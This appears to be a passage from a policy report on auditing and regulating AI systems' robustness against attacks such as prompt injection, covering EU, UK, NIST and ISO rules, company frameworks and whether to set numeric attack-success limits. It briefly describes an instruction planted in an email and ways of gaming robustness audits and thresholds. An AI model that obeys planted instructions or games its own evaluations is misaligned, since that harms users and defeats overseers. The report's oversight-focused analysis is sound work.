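The client can also mislead the public without corrupting anyone, by publishing only favourable audit reports. Suppose the assistant's true attack success rate is just above 0.5 per cent. The chance that 598 tests produce no successful attack is then about 5 per cent. If the client hires ten honest auditors in turn and each runs 598 tests, the chance that at least one finds no successful attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

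Registering every audit with an outside body before it starts would expose this. A regulator or insurer could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so a strict auditor wouldn't lose work. Auditors also need the right to publish their findings. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression.

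Conflicts of interest also affect people who design and grade these schemes. Five of the eight people who wrote *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* worked for TÜV Austria, which offers certification and would gain from the scheme the paper proposes. The paper limits the scheme to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it would not cover an agent that reads mail from strangers. Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write G42's framework, and they gave G42 the top score for external audit. They disclose the connection and publish the quotations and reasons behind every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

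### What laws and standards require

Auditors need criteria to assess a system against. The main public rules and guidelines mention deliberate attacks, but none of those discussed below limits how often attacks may succeed.

| Instrument | Status | Names adversarial attacks? | Requires evidence? | Sets a numeric limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with delayed dates | Yes | Yes, through documentation and a conformity assessment | No |
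| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Yes | Expects testing, but its guide gives no way to verify conformity | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Yes | Recommends testing and documentation | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 and TR 24029-1 | Technical standard and report | Yes, as adversarial data in 25059 | Describe qualities and methods of assessment | No |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a fraudster who plants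 an instruction in an email is trying to alter the system's outputs, so the general duty should cover this attack.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering how a deployed system behaves when someone interferes with it, not theft of the underlying model. That fits most of the article's text, although "confidentiality attacks" could include some ways of copying a model. Other duties in the Act apply to attacks indirectly. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) counts at least 20 that concern security, safety or robustness, including a duty to report serious incidents, which an attack could cause.

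The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that it gives no metrics or acceptability thresholds and leaves such details to technical standards.

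The EU has also given providers more time to comply than it first planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment also clarified a grace period for some systems.

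An assistant that only summarises business mail would probably not count as high-risk. If the company used it to rank job applicants, it probably would, and Article 15 would apply. The same planted instruction could work in both cases, so the duty depends on what the system is used for, not on how easily someone can attack it.

The UK's AI cyber security code is voluntary and is the basis for the technical specification TS 104 223 from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the British government, lists prompt injection, data poisoning, evasion, model extraction and several other attacks. It works through cases such as a hospital's chatbot and a software company's fraud detector. It leaves out how to verify that an organisation meets each provision, because standards bodies have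 a separate process for that. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. An auditor using only the guide could discuss whether a yearly test was frequent enough, but would have no fixed rule to apply.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts this approach with the EU's binding duties. The framework, published in 2023, lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns but leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for uses such as language models and agents. These controls can specify which protections to install, but an organisation can install them all and still not know how often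 attacks succeed.

International standards don't yet fill the gap. Tamponi and colleagues found that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by late 2025, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, gave just a general overview of methods for assessing neural networks. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish. The planned ISO/IEC 24029-3 should include tests and metrics, but it also covers only neural networks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so certification is evidence about the organisation's process and doesn't show that a particular product resists attack.

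### Company frameworks and the word "robustly"

California instead makes a company's own promises enforceable. Its law SB-53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing risk. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily decide whether a company had broken a promise to test every three months than a promise to test "as appropriate".

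Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the 2026 revision of the study, which was first published in December 2025, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so some of the weaknesses are in areas where other companies already have stronger commitments.

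These scores measure what the companies have written down, not how safely they behave. A company would score well for impressive promises that it ignored, and badly if it had excellent private practices but a short public document. For Anthropic, the study covers the May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The scores for numerical limits were especially low. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent, the example Stelling and colleagues give. xAI wrote that its models should "robustly" resist manipulation and adversarial attacks but did not define the word. Stelling and colleagues object that much of a threshold's value comes from knowing beforehand what counts as robust. Without a definition, xAI could call almost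 any test result robust after seeing it.

The same framework does contain numbers, including a requirement that xAI's models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before deployment. Stelling and colleagues treat this as an indicator of how dangerous the model is, not as a requirement for how well its safeguards must work. That distinction seems too strict, because a model's refusal rate depends partly on its safeguards. They make a stronger criticism that xAI doesn't explain why 1 in 20 is an acceptable rate or publish details of the test. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, a user would have a roughly even chance of getting one within 14 attempts.

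xAI's other limit shows that a number can be precise and still demand little. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the framework requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

Companies can also remove numbers from their frameworks when they become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the version it published in August 2025 did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, though this doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason. Google DeepMind similarly rewrote a definition that had given doubling the pace of AI research as an example, and the new version uses the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues noticed both changes because the earlier versions were specific enough to compare. They want companies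 to publish a record of each change and the reasons for it.

### Should rules contain numbers?

The main arguments for numeric limits are that they make products easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. If one supplier declares an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent and another declares 5 per cent, against the same kind of attacker with the same number of attempts, a buyer can tell which product is safer. The buyer could not tell if both suppliers promised only "appropriate" protection. A regulator can also show that a supplier broke a limit of 1 per cent, whereas a dispute over whether a system performs "robustly" may depend on whose expert is more persuasive.

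The best argument for qualitative duties is that no single number suits every use. A general limit of 1 per cent would be too strict for some systems and too loose for others. Tamponi and colleagues observe that resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The kind of error that matters also varies. A filter that selects videos for children should reject some harmless ones if that keeps harmful ones out, while a shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters.

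Suppliers can also game numerical limits. Suppose a rule allows an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, and 10 out of 1,000 attempts succeed. The supplier fails with a rate of 1 per cent, but it can add 1,000 attempts that are bound to fail, which lowers the rate to 0.5 per cent without changing the product. A rule with a fixed set of attacks prevents this, but developers can then train against that set, as with any public benchmark. Attack methods also change faster than most laws, so a test that was demanding when legislators wrote it may soon become easy.

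Another objection to fixed thresholds is that they could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for this point. It is a reason for a company to hesitate before binding itself alone, but a much weaker objection to a legal limit, which would bind its rivals too.

Qualitative duties can be gamed, as numerical limits can. A company required to conduct "appropriate" testing can choose a weak test and call it appropriate. Supporters of qualitative duties can answer that a competent auditor would object, and Stelling and colleagues agree that auditing can hold companies to account even when their public commitments are loose. But this works only if the auditor may judge the outcome, because if the duty sets no limit and the audit covers only procedure, nobody checks whether the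 system is secure enough.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards would define terms and principles, while separate standards for each field would identify the relevant risks and suitable tests. A shared collection of methods and benchmarks, to which companies could contribute, would be easier to update than the standards themselves. This would make tests fit their context and keep them useful for longer, although a regulator would need to stop companies from contributing tests that favor their own products.

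Legislators could combine this with a duty to declare a limit. The EU already takes a similar approach to accuracy, requiring providers to publish the figure without setting a minimum. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* also lists a duty to include robustness and cybersecurity information, such as metrics, in the instructions for use. A stronger version would require the provider of a high-risk system to state the highest attack success rate it accepts, the attacker and number of attempts it assumes, and the evidence that the system stays within the limit. An auditor could then test that claim, and a regulator could reject a limit that was too loose for the way the system is used.

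Where failure would mainly harm outsiders, as with a model that helps diagnose patients, the regulator should set the upper limit itself. It could publish the limit with an expiry date and keep some of the test attacks secret until an independent auditor runs them.
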